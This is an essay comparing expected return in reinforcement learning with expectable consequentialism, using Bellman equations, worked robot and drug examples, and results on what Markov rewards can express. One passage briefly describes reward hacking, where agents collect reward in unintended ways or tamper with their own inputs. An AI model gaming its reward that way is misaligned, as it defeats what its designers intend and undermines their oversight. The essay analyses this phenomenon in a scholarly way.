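# Expected return in reinforcement learning as a form of expectable consequentialism

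## Expectable consequences and expected return

Consequentialism is the family of moral views on which the rightness of an act depends only on consequences, either of the act itself or of something related to it, such as a general rule. Expectable consequentialism is the view in this family that an act is right if its expected value, given the evidence available to the agent, is at least as high as that of any alternative. An expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Reinforcement learning methods aim for the highest expected return, roughly the average total of future rewards.

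The two ideas have the same mathematical form. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the search for behaviour with the highest expected sum of rewards as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle, decision theory's standard rule for choices under uncertainty. Several authors have gone further and concluded that reinforcement learning already implements a consequentialist ethics. Whether they are right depends on details that the word "expected" leaves unspecified, above all whose probabilities are used and what is being averaged.

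### Which consequences count

The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, held what philosophers now call actual consequentialism: an act is right if its actual consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the case of Alice, who meets a runaway teenager asking for money to get home. She reasonably believes that a bus ticket will help, so she buys one and puts the teenager on the bus. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. On this view, Alice acted wrongly. Opponents think this verdict is so absurd that it refutes the theory. Some utilitarians accept the verdict but say Alice's wrongdoing was blameless, while others change which consequences count.

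There is more than one way to change them, as a family with some bad meat shows. Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing the rot on it, though he would have seen it had he been paying attention. His wife Carol does notice the rot, but she does not want to buy more meat, so she serves it anyway and hopes that nobody will fall ill. Their son Don knows too little about food to realize that rotten meat makes people sick, and he gives some to his little sister. Each time, somebody falls ill. The verdicts come out as follows (the encyclopedia spells out most of them, and the rest follow from the descriptions):

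| Consequences that count | Alice | Bob | Carol | Don |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Foreseen by the agent | not wrong | not wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| Foreseeable by the agent | not wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| Objectively likely | not wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Intended | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |

Neither Don nor Alice could have foreseen the harm. But rotten meat is likely to make a child ill whether or not Don knows it, whereas nothing about Alice's bus made a crash likely. Some philosophers deny that probabilities can be objective in this way. Even so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people better informed than Don could have foreseen the illness.

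Expectable consequentialism comes closest to the row for foreseeable consequences, but an expected value depends on how probable each consequence is, not only on whether it could be foreseen. Alice could in a sense foresee the accident, since everybody knows that buses sometimes crash, but the chance was tiny compared with the good she could expect to do. Suppose that getting the teenager home is worth 10 units, that a fatal crash is worth minus 100,000, and that one trip in ten million ends in such a crash. The possible crash then lowers the expected value of the ticket by about 0.01, to about 9.99. If doing nothing is worth 0, Alice did the right thing even though the bus crashed.

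Under this weighting, an act can also be wrong even if it turns out well. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, imagines driving towards a familiar junction in the middle of the night. Other cars are rare, and getting home sooner would let the driver send an email that saves many people a lot of money, but there is a small chance of a crash that would kill someone. If we suppose that no car is in fact coming, an objectivist, who judges by what would actually happen, finds speeding through acceptable. A prospectivist judges by what it would be rational to choose given the limits on what the driver can know, and so must count the possible deaths even though the road is empty. Mason sides with prospectivism in this debate, where a common example is a doctor choosing among drugs of uncertain effect. Prospectivists usually rank options by expected utility, though Mason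 leaves room for other rules, such as guarding against the worst outcome when the risk falls on one person.

### Facts, evidence and beliefs

Derek Parfit gave the standpoints from which one can judge an act their usual names. The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* quotes the definitions from Parfit's *On What Matters*. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.

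In the magazine's candy example, somebody takes candy from a baby for fun, without knowing that it contains a deadly poison. The act is wrong relative to the thief's beliefs but right relative to the facts, because it saves the baby's life. Somebody else kindly lets a baby keep its candy, although the wrapper warns that the contents are poisonous to infants, and fails to conclude that the candy is dangerous. That act is fine relative to the person's beliefs but wrong relative to both the evidence and the facts. Bob's hamburger case resembles the second one if rot he could have seen by looking counts as evidence he had. Expectable consequentialism is an evidence-relative view, so it needs some account of what counts as a person's evidence. Bob acted wrongly if his evidence includes whatever a glance would have revealed, but not if it includes only what he had taken in.

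An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine questions whether "wrong" really has so many senses. It argues that keeping a single sense and asking what would be wrong given only a particular body of information fails too. For example, the question of what a woman ought to do given only that she made a promise has no answer, because it depends on whether she promised freely, whether something more urgent has come up, and so on without end. This is a real difficulty when the information is a short list of known facts. An expected value avoids it, or at least moves it elsewhere, by assigning probabilities to whatever the evidence leaves open, including the possibility that she promised under duress. An evidence-relative verdict therefore requires probabilities for everything that matters, and someone has to explain where they come from.

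Mason separates three ingredients of a prospective judgement: the agent's beliefs about the situation, the probabilities, and the values. For each, one can independently choose what the agent actually has or what it would be reasonable to have (or, for values, perhaps what is correct). Mason reads the philosopher Frank Jackson as combining the agent's actual beliefs with reasonable probabilities and the true account of value, and objects that actual beliefs can be crazy. Mason's own version uses the beliefs, probabilities and grasp of value of a reasonable agent, who need not be perfectly rational. So "expected value" is not a definite quantity until someone fixes all three ingredients.

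### Criterion and procedure

An old objection to utilitarianism is that nobody can calculate all the consequences of every act for every person for all time. The standard reply distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. Most consequentialists offer only a criterion. Bentham did not expect people to run his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgement, and Sidgwick held that people need not consciously aim at the end that supplies the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where physics determines the flight of the ball although golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. It also compares it to investment, where the criterion is total return, but the best procedure for most people may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about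 individual shares.

People who try to calculate utilities make mistakes, and if the mistakes do enough damage, the utilitarian criterion itself implies that they ought to follow rules of thumb or moral intuition instead. Critics complain that a theory loses its force if agents ignore it when they make real decisions. Defenders answer that the criterion is still useful for choosing between decision procedures and improving them.

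The distinction between a standard of rightness and a decision procedure is independent of the one between actual and expectable consequences. An actual consequentialist may recommend calculating expected values as the best available method, while an expectable consequentialist may hold that expected value makes acts right but that nobody should calculate it. For a trained program, one can likewise ask whether its designers select its behaviour by expected return and, separately, whether the program computes anything like expected return when it acts.

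### States, rewards and values

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. The state is the situation the agent faces, here the room's current temperature. The action is what the agent does, which is to turn the heater on or off. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number that is 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The room then warms or cools at a rate that depends on physics and that the thermostat can't control. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state, such as "heater on below 70 degrees, otherwise off." At the start of training, the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the switching that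 brought more reward becomes more frequent, until the thermostat follows something like that policy.

The theory usually assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next. A problem of this kind is a Markov decision process. Its dynamics are the probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

One reward says little about how well an agent is doing, since a good action may pay off only later. The return from time $t$ onwards therefore adds up all the rewards still to come:

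$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward matters. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction could go on forever, and it makes quick success worth more than slow success. Murphy also interprets discounting as the assumption that the interaction has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step.

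The return is what actually happens on one run, and it differs from run to run, because the environment is partly random and the policy may be too. The value function is its average. For a state $s$ and a policy $\pi$,

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right],$$

the expected return for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. A companion function, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Both are relative to a policy. How good a state is depends on what the agent will go on to do there.

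Since the return from now on equals the present reward plus the discounted return from the next step, the values of neighbouring states have to fit together. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, states how:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\pi(s')\Big]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$, and $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. For the best possible policy, one replaces the average over actions with the best single action:

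$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\Big]$$

### A delivery in two steps

Suppose a delivery robot is at a depot with one parcel, and $\gamma = 0.9$. It can take the road, which uses a little energy (reward −1) and always leads to the customer's door. Or it can take a footbridge (reward 0), which leads to the door with probability 0.8 but leaves the robot stuck on ice with probability 0.2. At the door, it can hand over the parcel for a reward of 10, or leave it on the step for a reward of 12 if nobody steals it and 0 if somebody does, each with probability 0.5. If the robot is stuck, it can only call for rescue, with a reward of −20.

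The Bellman equation works from the end backwards. Handing over the parcel yields 10 and leaving it on the step yields 6 on average, so the door has an optimal value of 10. Being stuck has a value of −20. At the depot, then:

- Road: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8
- Footbridge: 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20)) = 3.6

The best policy takes the road and hands the parcel over. The same places have different values under a worse policy. For example, if the robot always left parcels on the step, the door would be worth 6, and taking the road would be worth 4.4.

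The road brings a return of 8 every time. The footbridge brings 9 on four days out of five and −18 on the fifth, so on most days it would have turned out better than the road. By expected return the robot was still right to take the road on those days, but an actual consequentialist who thought only rewards mattered would have to say that it chose wrongly.

### Hidden states and learned estimates

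So far the ice has been pure chance. More realistically, the bridge is either icy or not before the robot sets out, and the robot cannot see it from the depot. Researchers call this partial observability. In theory, the agent can deal with it by using a belief state, which consists of the probabilities of the hidden states of the world given everything the agent has observed. Suppose the bridge is icy on one day in five, and there is frost in the depot yard on 90 per cent of icy days and 20 per cent of other days. When the robot sees frost, Bayes' rule (the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence) raises the probability of ice from 20 to about 53 per cent, and the value of the footbridge falls to about −5.3. When the yard is clear, the probability of ice drops to about 3 per cent and the footbridge is worth about 8.2, slightly more than the road. So the best policy now is to cross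 the bridge on clear mornings. On the rare clear morning when the bridge is icy, the robot is in Alice's position.

*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) describes the general construction, which turns the partly observed problem into a fully observed one by treating the belief state as the state and averaging the reward over the hidden possibilities. An optimal policy needs no information about the past beyond the belief state. The belief state is also the closest thing in reinforcement learning to the philosophers' "evidence available to the agent". Computing it exactly is infeasible for all but small problems, as Murphy explains, so engineers use substitutes. They give the agent its last few observations, or they use a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries a running summary of the past without explicitly representing uncertainty.

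The robot example also took the probabilities as known, which they rarely are. An agent that lacks them has to estimate values from experience. It can wait until a run is over and use the return it received, or it can bootstrap, which means updating one value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate. The simplest such rule, temporal-difference learning, is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big],$$

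where $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Say that the robot currently values the depot at 5 and the door at 10, and that $\eta$ is 0.1. It takes the road and receives −1. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the estimate for the depot moves from 5 to 5.3, before the robot has delivered anything. Had it wrongly valued the door at 20, the target would have been 17 and the depot would have moved to 6.2, so that an error about one place spreads to the place before it. When engineers use a learned value estimate of this sort to train a policy, they call it the critic.

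### Training language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, fit this scheme with several parts missing. Developers first train such a model to predict text and then adjust it by reinforcement learning. In the usual set-up, as Lambert describes it, the state is a prompt from a training set and the action is the model's whole answer. The episode then ends, so there is nothing to discount. *DéjàQ* (2026) instead treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action and the text so far as the state. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward an answer deserves. The larger the gap between two answers' scores, the more confidently the reward model predicts which one people would prefer. For questions with checkable answers, a program instead compares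 the result with a known solution, or runs the model's code through tests, and typically returns a reward of 1 or 0. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes the objective in this case as the expected reward over the prompts in the dataset and the model's sampled answers. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book, regards the two sources of reward as complementary, because automatic checks capture only a narrow notion of quality and many tasks have no answer to check. DeepSeek combined them in its R1 model of 2025, with long training on checkable reasoning problems and then a mixed stage that added reward models for general requests. Some developers have since begun training separate specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in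 its own field, and merging their skills into one model.

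## The claim that reinforcement learning is already consequentialist

Roff (2020) makes the strongest form of the claim in *Expected Utilitarianism*, arguing that a reinforcement learner is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act separately by the pleasure and pain it produces. On this account, the mathematics of reward represents the logic of utilitarianism, so engineers who train AI to maximize reward have adopted, without saying so, a moral theory they might reject if questioned about it.

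Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes Roff approvingly but claims much less. Gabriel challenges the hope that engineers can first work out how to give an AI values and then load whichever values they like, because the method may favour some values over others. Gabriel thinks it will probably be easier to align AI with moral theories that, like reinforcement learning, maximize something over time under uncertainty. Act utilitarianism is the best known of these. This is a forecast about engineering effort, and it could be right even if no reinforcement learner were a utilitarian in any sense.

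Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask which parts of a reinforcement learning system one can sensibly call good, right or justified. They begin by treating the reward as the agent's own interest. An action in a given state is then good if its reward is positive and bad if it is negative. The right action, however, is the one that belongs to the optimal policy, so it can be locally bad. For example, the delivery robot gets a reward of −1 for taking the road, but taking the road is still right because it is part of the optimal policy. Policies can also be right or wrong, better or worse. Because rewards come in degrees and rightness does not, a reward cannot be right or wrong. It is more like an amount of goodness, or a reason for acting.

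All of this concerns prudence. Knoks and Slavkovik say that designers need a separate reward function for morality, where the same terms apply with "morally" in front. The two kinds of reward can conflict, as self-interest and morality do in people, and the learning algorithm doesn't determine which kind a given reward is. Knoks and Slavkovik also see a problem with using one number for either purpose, because a single reward allows only one respect in which anything can be good. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is good for the smoker in one respect (pleasure) and bad in another (health).

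### Roff's premises

One can set out Roff's argument like this:

1. A utilitarian seeks the greatest total good, and a reinforcement learner seeks the greatest total reward.
2. Each identifies the good by a signal that is not itself moral: pleasure and pain for the utilitarian, reward for the learner.
3. Each uses maximization both as the standard for acts and as the method of choosing them.
4. Each has to rely on estimates of what will happen, and therefore goes by foreseeable consequences.
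5. So a reinforcement learner follows the logic of hedonistic act utilitarianism.

The comparison of totals leaves out whose good is counted. Roff illustrates act utilitarianism with someone who jumps a queue because it will bring them more pleasure. That is egoist reasoning, since an act utilitarian would have to subtract the annoyance and lost time of everyone behind them. Roff does note that utilitarianism is not egoism, but an agent that maximizes its own reward resembles an egoist at least as closely as it does a utilitarian.

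Reward is also a poor match for pleasure. The thermostat's reward for keeping a room near 70 degrees is not a measure of anyone's pleasure. For a hedonist, pleasure is good in itself, while designers usually choose a reward as a stand-in for something else they want. The entry on consequentialism in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) stresses that consequentialism as such has no particular theory of the good, so hedonism would be an additional claim even if the rest of the argument held. Roff's best evidence for hedonism is reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. Roff compares this to Bentham's remark that push-pin is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Agents that tamper with their own inputs resemble people who plug into Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies the best feelings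 possible. The parallel fits an agent that values reward itself, but whether trained agents do is an empirical question.

Roff knows the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure but argues that it tends to collapse. The example is rule utilitarianism, on which people should follow generally beneficial rules. According to its critics, it turns back into act utilitarianism whenever breaking a rule would do more good. This argument confuses the distinction between criterion and procedure with the distinction between act and rule consequentialism, a mistake the International Encyclopedia of Ethics warns against. Rule consequentialists disagree with act consequentialists about what makes an act right. An act consequentialist may follow the same rules as a method while holding that only the act's own consequences make it right. Criterion and procedure are therefore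 distinct even if rule utilitarianism collapses. In reinforcement learning, a policy can score well by expected return without calculating anything.

The premise about estimates is the best of the four. Roff points out that a learner updates its estimates, sometimes from other estimates, and corrects them when the actual outcomes arrive. This fits the view that foreseeable consequences are the ones that matter. Roff's wording is wrong in one place, because the learner estimates expected return, not "the probability of maximizing its reward". In the first version of the delivery example, the footbridge was more likely to bring the higher return, but the road had the higher expected return. Expectable consequentialism would favour the road for the same reason, so correcting the wording helps Roff's case.

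Roff makes a concession that weakens the claim more. Utilitarians such as Mill relied on social feelings and moral education, which a reinforcement learner lacks, and discovering that a policy maximizes a reward does not show that anyone ought to follow it. Consequentialism is a view about what makes acts right, and a training objective is not a view. At most, the designers might hold that view and use the objective to apply it.

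Roff also appeals to history, arguing that the "utility" of decision theory descends from Bentham's through the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose work Bellman built on. However, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers any preferences that meet a few consistency conditions, as Hibbard (2015) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, so it can cover a sadist's preferences too.

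### Rules inside the reward

The reward in the Bellman equation depends on the action as well as the state, so designers can penalize an action whatever follows from it. Suppose the delivery robot could finish sooner by lying to customers. If the designers give every lie a reward of −50, the robot will avoid any lie that gains it less than 50. Hibbard makes the more general point that a utility function can express a rule-based ethics by scoring a whole history on the number and severity of the rules the agent breaks in it. He considers this better than rules alone, because it determines what the agent should do when every option breaks a rule.

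The translation is only partly faithful to deontology. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong in themselves, typically say that one must not kill even to prevent several killings by others. Similarly, the robot's penalty covers only its own lies, so it has no reason to lie to stop two other robots from lying. But it may lie now to avoid telling more lies later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a lie now carries a penalty of 50, and two lies $n$ steps later carry a discounted penalty of $100 \times 0.9^n$, which is about 53 for six steps and 48 for seven. So the robot would lie now if that were the only way to avoid telling two lies six steps later, but not seven steps later. Someone who thinks lying is simply wrong would forbid the lie in both cases.

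Philosophers call the general strategy consequentializing. Douglas Portmore's method, quoted in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, is to take whatever a non-consequentialist theory regards as relevant to the status of acts and count it as relevant to the ranking of outcomes. For example, if I must not kill one innocent person to save five from being killed, then the outcome in which I kill is worse from my point of view, even if an impartial observer would rank it higher. Critics answer that this relabels the dispute without settling it. Paul Hurley adds that one can equally well "deontologize" any consequentialist theory.

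This creates a dilemma for the claim that reinforcement learning is consequentialist. If rules written into a reward still count as consequentialism because the agent maximizes something, then almost every moral theory counts, and calling reinforcement learning consequentialist is not very informative. If such rules do not count, then an agent's ethics depends on what its designers put in the reward, and the method itself is not consequentialist.

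In practice, researchers have done both. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed work published before January 2024 on using reinforcement learning to make machines behave ethically. They list eleven works as consequentialist, twelve as deontological and thirteen as based on the values of human experts. Most of the papers name no moral theory, so the reviewers classified them themselves, counting a system as deontological if its designers had coded norms and then optimized a utility function. The near-even split is evidence against the idea that using reinforcement learning requires consequentialism. It is weaker evidence against Gabriel's forecast, since many of the test cases were toy problems, such as grids with forbidden squares or a Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts.

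Gabriel expected particular trouble with rights, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of the general good. The most promising technique in 2020, optimization under constraints, required designers to specify the constraints fully in advance and satisfied them only approximately. Gabriel also thought that Kantian ethics would demand an understanding of reasons well beyond most agents of the time. That obstacle has shrunk, since chatbots can now discuss reasons at length. In more recent work on constraints, *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) keeps ethics out of the reward, which covers only the mission, such as getting quickly from A to B. A formula in a logic of duty prohibits certain classes of behaviour. The logic, called Expected Act Utilitarianism, derives an agent's duties from maximizing value, so the constraint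 itself involves a second maximization.

### Impartiality, time and risk

Utilitarians count everybody's happiness equally, and the International Encyclopedia of Ethics treats impartiality as essential to consequentialism in general. The Bellman equation does not require impartiality. Hibbard, for example, imagines a corporation whose AI maximizes the discounted sum of the company's profits, then derives the general formula for rational agents by replacing profit with any utility.

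Designers can choose an impartial reward, but they still have to decide what impartiality requires. Suppose one policy gives two people lives worth 10 and 2, and another gives each of them a life worth 5. A learner can maximize either the sum of their welfare or the sum of the logarithms of their welfare, which gives more weight to gains for the badly off. The unequal policy scores higher on the first reward, by 12 to 10, and the equal policy scores higher on the second, by about 3.2 to 3.0.

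Discounting is a moral assumption too when the rewards stand for welfare. Hibbard introduces the discount rate through accounting, where a dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year because one can invest it, but nobody can invest a pain-free day. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per year, one death today counts as much as about 150 deaths 500 years from now, and an impartial consequentialist would ask why the date matters so much. Murphy interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step. That would provide a reason if the number were a serious estimate of that probability, but engineers often choose it for convenience.

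Expected return and expectable consequentialism do, however, share neutrality about risk. If the reward is the number of lives saved, an agent will prefer a coin flip between saving 201 people and saving nobody over a certainty of saving 100. A designer who dislikes this can make the reward grow more slowly as the number of survivors rises, just as a consequentialist can deny that value is proportional to lives saved. Both would still rank options by their expected value on the new scale. Mason departs from this rule by suggesting that one might guard against the worst outcome when the risk falls on a single person.

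Caring about the spread of returns also causes a technical problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) describes an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5. If the agent dislikes variance enough, it should instead choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it must remember the first reward. But no reward that depends only on the current state and action can make a policy that uses this memory better than every policy that doesn't. Including the first reward in the state solves the problem in this case.

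### What a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state. They considered tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of courses of events, and proved that some tasks of each kind have no Markov reward that expresses them. On a grid, for example, no such reward makes the four policies of always going left, right, up or down better than all the others.

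A legal example shows why. Suppose that a program decides two similar cases in turn and should treat them alike, either leniently in both or strictly in both. Let $f_L$ and $f_S$ be what a lenient and a strict verdict in the first case contribute to the return, and $g_L$ and $g_S$ the same for the second case. Then

$$(f_L + g_L) + (f_S + g_S) = (f_L + g_S) + (f_S + g_L).$$

The values of the two consistent policies add up to the same total as those of the two inconsistent ones, so the consistent policies cannot both be better than both of the others. The difficulty disappears if the state in the second case includes the first verdict, because the designers can then reward a match. Similarly, a reward can favour turning up for lunch because of yesterday's promise only if today's state contains a record of the promise. These are limits on the agent's memory, and a consequentialist who keeps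 a record of past verdicts and promises need not share them.

In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, which has more to do with ethics, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can distinguish them. A robot that would steal from a vault it never enters gets the same return as one that would not. People who care about character may think the first robot is worse, but someone who judges only by consequences has no grounds to. In this respect, the form of expected return does favour consequentialism.

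Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a task in a known, finite environment, or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all conditions, some sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the share of such sets was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for anyone who wants to encode a moral rule, since people expect moral rules to hold in more than one setting.

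Bowling and colleagues give exact conditions. They represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They then prove that an expected sum of Markov rewards can represent the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
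- **Independence:** if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a lottery with an apple as a prize to the same lottery with a banana in its place.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that event.

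The value of a history that starts with event $t$ and continues with $h$ is then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The discount can vary from one event to another. Without the last axiom, the preference still corresponds to a reward, but the reward may depend on the entire history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. If rewards are allowed to depend on the entire history, then any morality that satisfies the first four axioms counts as maximizing expected reward, which is a mathematical form of consequentializing.

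Not every morality satisfies these axioms. Completeness excludes the view that some values, perhaps justice and mercy, are incomparable, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode only goals that reject incomparability. Continuity excludes absolute priorities. If no gain could justify even a tiny risk of violating a right, then no gamble that includes the violation is exactly as good as a modest but harmless outcome. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a recent system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that ranks several rewards and always maximizes the higher-ranked ones first. Knoks and Slavkovik object that a fixed ranking is too rigid, because keeping a promise may matter less than saving a drowning child but more than meeting some other need.

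Limits on average risk violate independence. Suppose a delivery firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the average risk to pedestrians within a limit. Schedule A yields 10 extra deliveries at exactly the permitted risk, B yields 30 at one unit above it, and C yields none at one unit below it. The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But it prefers a coin flip between B and C to one between A and C, because the first averages 15 extra deliveries at the permitted risk and the second averages only 5. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the point to animals that must gather food while keeping danger within a survival budget.

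*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of several rewards can characterize any set of deterministic policies, though Bowling and colleagues point out that the extra expressive power requires violating at least one axiom. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that much of the history of rewards has more to do with what they make it possible to compute than with what they can express. This lends some support to Gabriel's forecast. Total welfare fits into a single number if somebody can measure it, whereas a morality of incomparable values or absolute rights may need several rewards, separate constraints or a long memory, all of which complicate training.

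Roff's claim holds only for the form that reinforcement learning and expectable consequentialism share. Both rank options by a probability-weighted average on a single scale, so both must compare everything on that scale and be neutral about risk along it. In reinforcement learning, whoever writes the reward decides what the scale measures, which could be the happiness of all sentient beings, one company's profits or the number of lies a robot tells.

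## What the value function averages over

The reward defines how good each outcome is, but a value function also has to weight outcomes by probabilities. Researchers use $V$ for averages that use quite different probabilities, and sometimes for a number that is not an average.

### Three quantities called V

For the delivery robot, crossing the footbridge is worth −18 if there is ice and 9 if there is none. These are *state values*, which depend on the true state of the world, including what the robot cannot observe. They average only over what is still a matter of chance, such as whether a thief will pass the customer's door. A state value resembles a judgement by objectively likely consequences, like the one that counts against Don for serving rotten meat.

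On a frosty morning, the robot has to weight these two numbers by the probability of ice given the frost, which produced the earlier figure of −5.3. This is the *belief value* of crossing. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, compute the belief value of a policy $\pi$ in the same way:

$$V_\pi(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,V_\pi(s)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability that the agent's belief state assigns to the hidden state $s$. The same policy appears in every term because a policy can respond only to what the agent observes. The robot cannot adopt the plan "cross if the bridge is dry, otherwise take the road", because it does not know whether the bridge is dry.

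Finally, the robot may contain a neural network that takes in its observations and outputs, say, −3. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) writes such a *network estimate* as $\hat V$ to distinguish it from the quantity the network is supposed to predict. The estimate is a product of training and can be systematically wrong.

Only the belief value is evidence-relative. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman defines an act's "expectable value" using epistemic probabilities, the degrees of belief that the agent's evidence warrants (Smith 2011, *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*). A belief state fits this definition if the agent started from reasonable probabilities and updated them by Bayes' rule. A state value uses facts that the agent lacks. A network estimate is more like an opinion, which the evidence may or may not support.

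### The drug case

The difference is clearest when the best act by the agent's evidence is certain not to be the best act in fact. Donald Regan described a case with this structure in 1980, and Frank Jackson retold it in 1991 as a story about a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for her patient, John. Drug B is sure to relieve his illness. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill's evidence does not favour either as the cure.

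As a partially observable problem, the case has two hidden states, "A cures" and "C cures", each with probability 0.5. Let a complete cure be worth 100, death −1000 and relief 80. Drug A then has a belief value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450, and so does drug C, while drug B has 80. In either hidden state some other drug is 20 units better than B, yet on Jill's evidence B is 530 units better than A or C. The exact numbers matter little, since B also has the highest expected value with Zimmerman's numbers (50, −100 and 40) and with those in Feldman's (2006) *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (100, −100 and 75).

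Expectable consequentialism gives the intuitive answer, drug B, because it counts how much better or worse each outcome would be as well as how probable it is. Another evidence-relative form of consequentialism tells people to do whatever their evidence suggests is the best act. Feldman points out that this rule can never select B, because Jill's evidence guarantees that B is second best. The probability of being the best drug is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for B.

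Zimmerman draws a stronger conclusion from the case. A conscientious doctor never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, but she would give drug B knowing that it is not the best drug. So an act is not wrong just because it falls short of the best, and Zimmerman thinks that expectable value determines what Jill ought to do in the only sense that matters to her.

Smith replies with another doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. Harry can do nothing, or he can prescribe one of two treatments that might leave the patient without the use of a hand, and he cannot estimate how likely any outcome is. A reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing fails to maximize expectable value. Smith thinks that a conscientious Harry would still do nothing, because its worst possible outcome is far less bad. By Zimmerman's reasoning, Harry's choice would refute the rule of maximizing expectable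 value in favour of one that minimizes the worst possible loss. Smith considers that conclusion wild and infers that the reasoning is faulty.

The objection does not affect the ranking of Jill's drugs, but an engineer modeling Harry with a belief state would have to give him the numbers he lacks.

### Tests, delays and a shortcut

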